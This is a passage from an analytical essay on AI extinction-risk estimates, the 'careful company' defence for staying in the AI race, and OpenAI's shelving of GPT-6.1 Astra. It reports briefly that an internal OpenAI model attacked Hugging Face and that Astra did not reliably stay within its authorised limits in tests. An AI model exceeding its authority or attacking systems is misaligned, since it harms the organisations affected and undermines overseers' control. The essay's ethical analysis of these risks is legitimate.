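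Two of his former colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, meaning getting AI systems to do what people intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said more senior people tend to be more concerned.

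In September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI at 25%. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has spoken of 10% to 20%. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

These numbers are hard to compare, because "really badly" might include disasters that most people survive, and not everyone gives a time limit. They can also be inconsistent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. When the question was specifically about humans losing control of AI, the typical answer was 10%, even though a catastrophe by one route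 can't be more likely than a catastrophe by any route. Such answers show that many researchers are worried, but they measure the danger poorly.

These companies' choices are clearer. On 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the July attack a "warning shot". Two days later, according to Nolan, the company began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model.

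### The careful company's defence

People at Anthropic defend staying in the race by arguing that somebody will build superhuman AI anyway, so it had better be whoever takes the most care. Coxon described this reasoning and rejected it. The argument differs from the excuse that a rival would have done the same, because it claims that the careful company's presence makes the world safer.

That is a claim about expected effects, and it could be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of extinction over the next decade would be 13% if the careful company dropped out. By staying, it develops safety methods that others copy, which lowers the chance by three points, but its models also lead rivals to hurry. If the hurry adds one point, the total is 11% and the company was right to stay. If it adds five, the total is 15% and staying made matters worse.

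Both totals are consistent with Hubinger's estimate, so we cannot use his figure to decide whether Anthropic should carry on. Getting this right matters because one percentage point of extinction risk for eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives. Evidence about how rivals respond to Anthropic's releases and safety policies could shift the judgement for or against carrying on.

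Even if the defence succeeds, it could show only that a careful company should stay near the frontier, not that the company should move as fast as it can. The company might also stay there while trying to arrange a joint slowdown. Amodei's call in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, which Altman and Musk endorsed, fits the defence better than silence would have. The defence also can't suit every company equally well. Marks said that AI developers keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors, but they can't all be more responsible than one another.

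Under the reasoning standard, the interests that may have influenced a decision matter. Marks named commercial pressure as well as fear of rivals. Nolan reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. These interests don't refute the defence, but they are a good reason to ask who inside the company argues against it and what evidence would make its leaders give it up. Coxon said that executives soften their language for the press and express fear in private. If that is right, it counts heavily against them, because the people at risk need to know what the leaders believe. Hubinger deserves some credit for stating such beliefs publicly.

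Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree about the danger, yet Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. Both decisions could be right, because each might reduce the risk. Coxon's job was to help make models more capable, whereas Hubinger's is to make them safer. The argument for Hubinger staying would be weaker if his work mainly gave Anthropic the confidence to go faster.

The other standards are of little help here. Only survivors could apply the outcome standard, and Nagel's limit on what good results can justify seems to fit this case especially well. A smaller disaster that investigators could trace to the race might change the verdict under the outcome standard. The counterfactual standard requires knowing how AI would have developed if, for example, Anthropic's founders had never left OpenAI to start a rival in 2021, which nobody can find out.

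### If the danger is not real

Many researchers put the risk far below 10%, and The Next Web reports that some put it at effectively zero because they don't expect the leap in capability on which the warnings depend. Other critics think the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that criticism but says it is hard to reconcile with months of conversations in which people inside the companies sounded increasingly frightened. It also acknowledges that outsiders cannot check such vague warnings.

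If the sceptics are right about the evidence, the leaders are not gambling with extinction by the expected-effect standard, whatever they believe. Under the reasoning standard, they can still be blamed. A man who fires a gun at a stranger, believing that it may be loaded, has done something terrible even if any competent person could have told him it was a toy. Leaders who sincerely believe there is a 10% chance of extinction and carry on without a very good reason are a little like him. If they don't believe it but say it for money, they are guilty of deceit instead.

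The two standards differ in the opposite direction for a leader who honestly mistakes a 10% risk for a negligible one, like the leader whose statisticians misled her. She chose wrongly if she added to the danger, but she deserves little blame. These are among the clearest cases in which the standards differ, and the difference doesn't depend on anything that has happened yet.

### Holding a model back

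OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the release because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

The company had held back a model before. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could write paragraphs of plausible text, but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to produce fake news, impersonate others and send spam. Many researchers complained that the secrecy was hype. The company released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By August two researchers who had studied at Brown University had published their own model of about the same size as the full GPT-2.

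| Standard | GPT-2 | GPT-6.1 Astra | What could change the verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Looks overcautious, at little cost | No harm from a release, but customers lost a tool | A break-in by the shelved model |
| Expected effect | Reasonable, since the danger was unclear and delay was cheap | Reasonable, given the test results | Heavy use of the model inside OpenAI |
| Counterfactual | Probably prevented very little | Unknown | A serious failure in further tests |
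| Reasoning | Fairly good, since OpenAI looked for misuse between stages | Promising, but the records are private | Emails showing why OpenAI decided to hold it |

When OpenAI judged GPT-2 in 2019, it was guessing how strangers might use a text generator. In 2026 it had test results from the model in question, and a few months earlier another of its models had attacked a real company. GPT-2 looks harmless now, so people who remember it may suspect that OpenAI was exaggerating again in 2026. That suspicion would deserve more weight if OpenAI had refused to let outsiders examine the results.

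Lawsuits and Senate inquiries may also have influenced the decision. If they did, Altman deserves less praise for it, but that does not make the decision wrong. It would also be some evidence that legal pressure works. The refusal would be better evidence of careful reasoning if OpenAI had written down, before the tests, what result would stop the release.

Holding a model back also protects people less than it did in 2019. The danger from GPT-2 came from the people who might use it, so OpenAI could reduce that danger by limiting access. But an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If GPT-6.1 Astra tends to exceed its authority, it could do so on OpenAI's own computers without any customers involved. Shelving the release was probably right, but how much safer it made anyone depends on what OpenAI lets the model do in the meantime.
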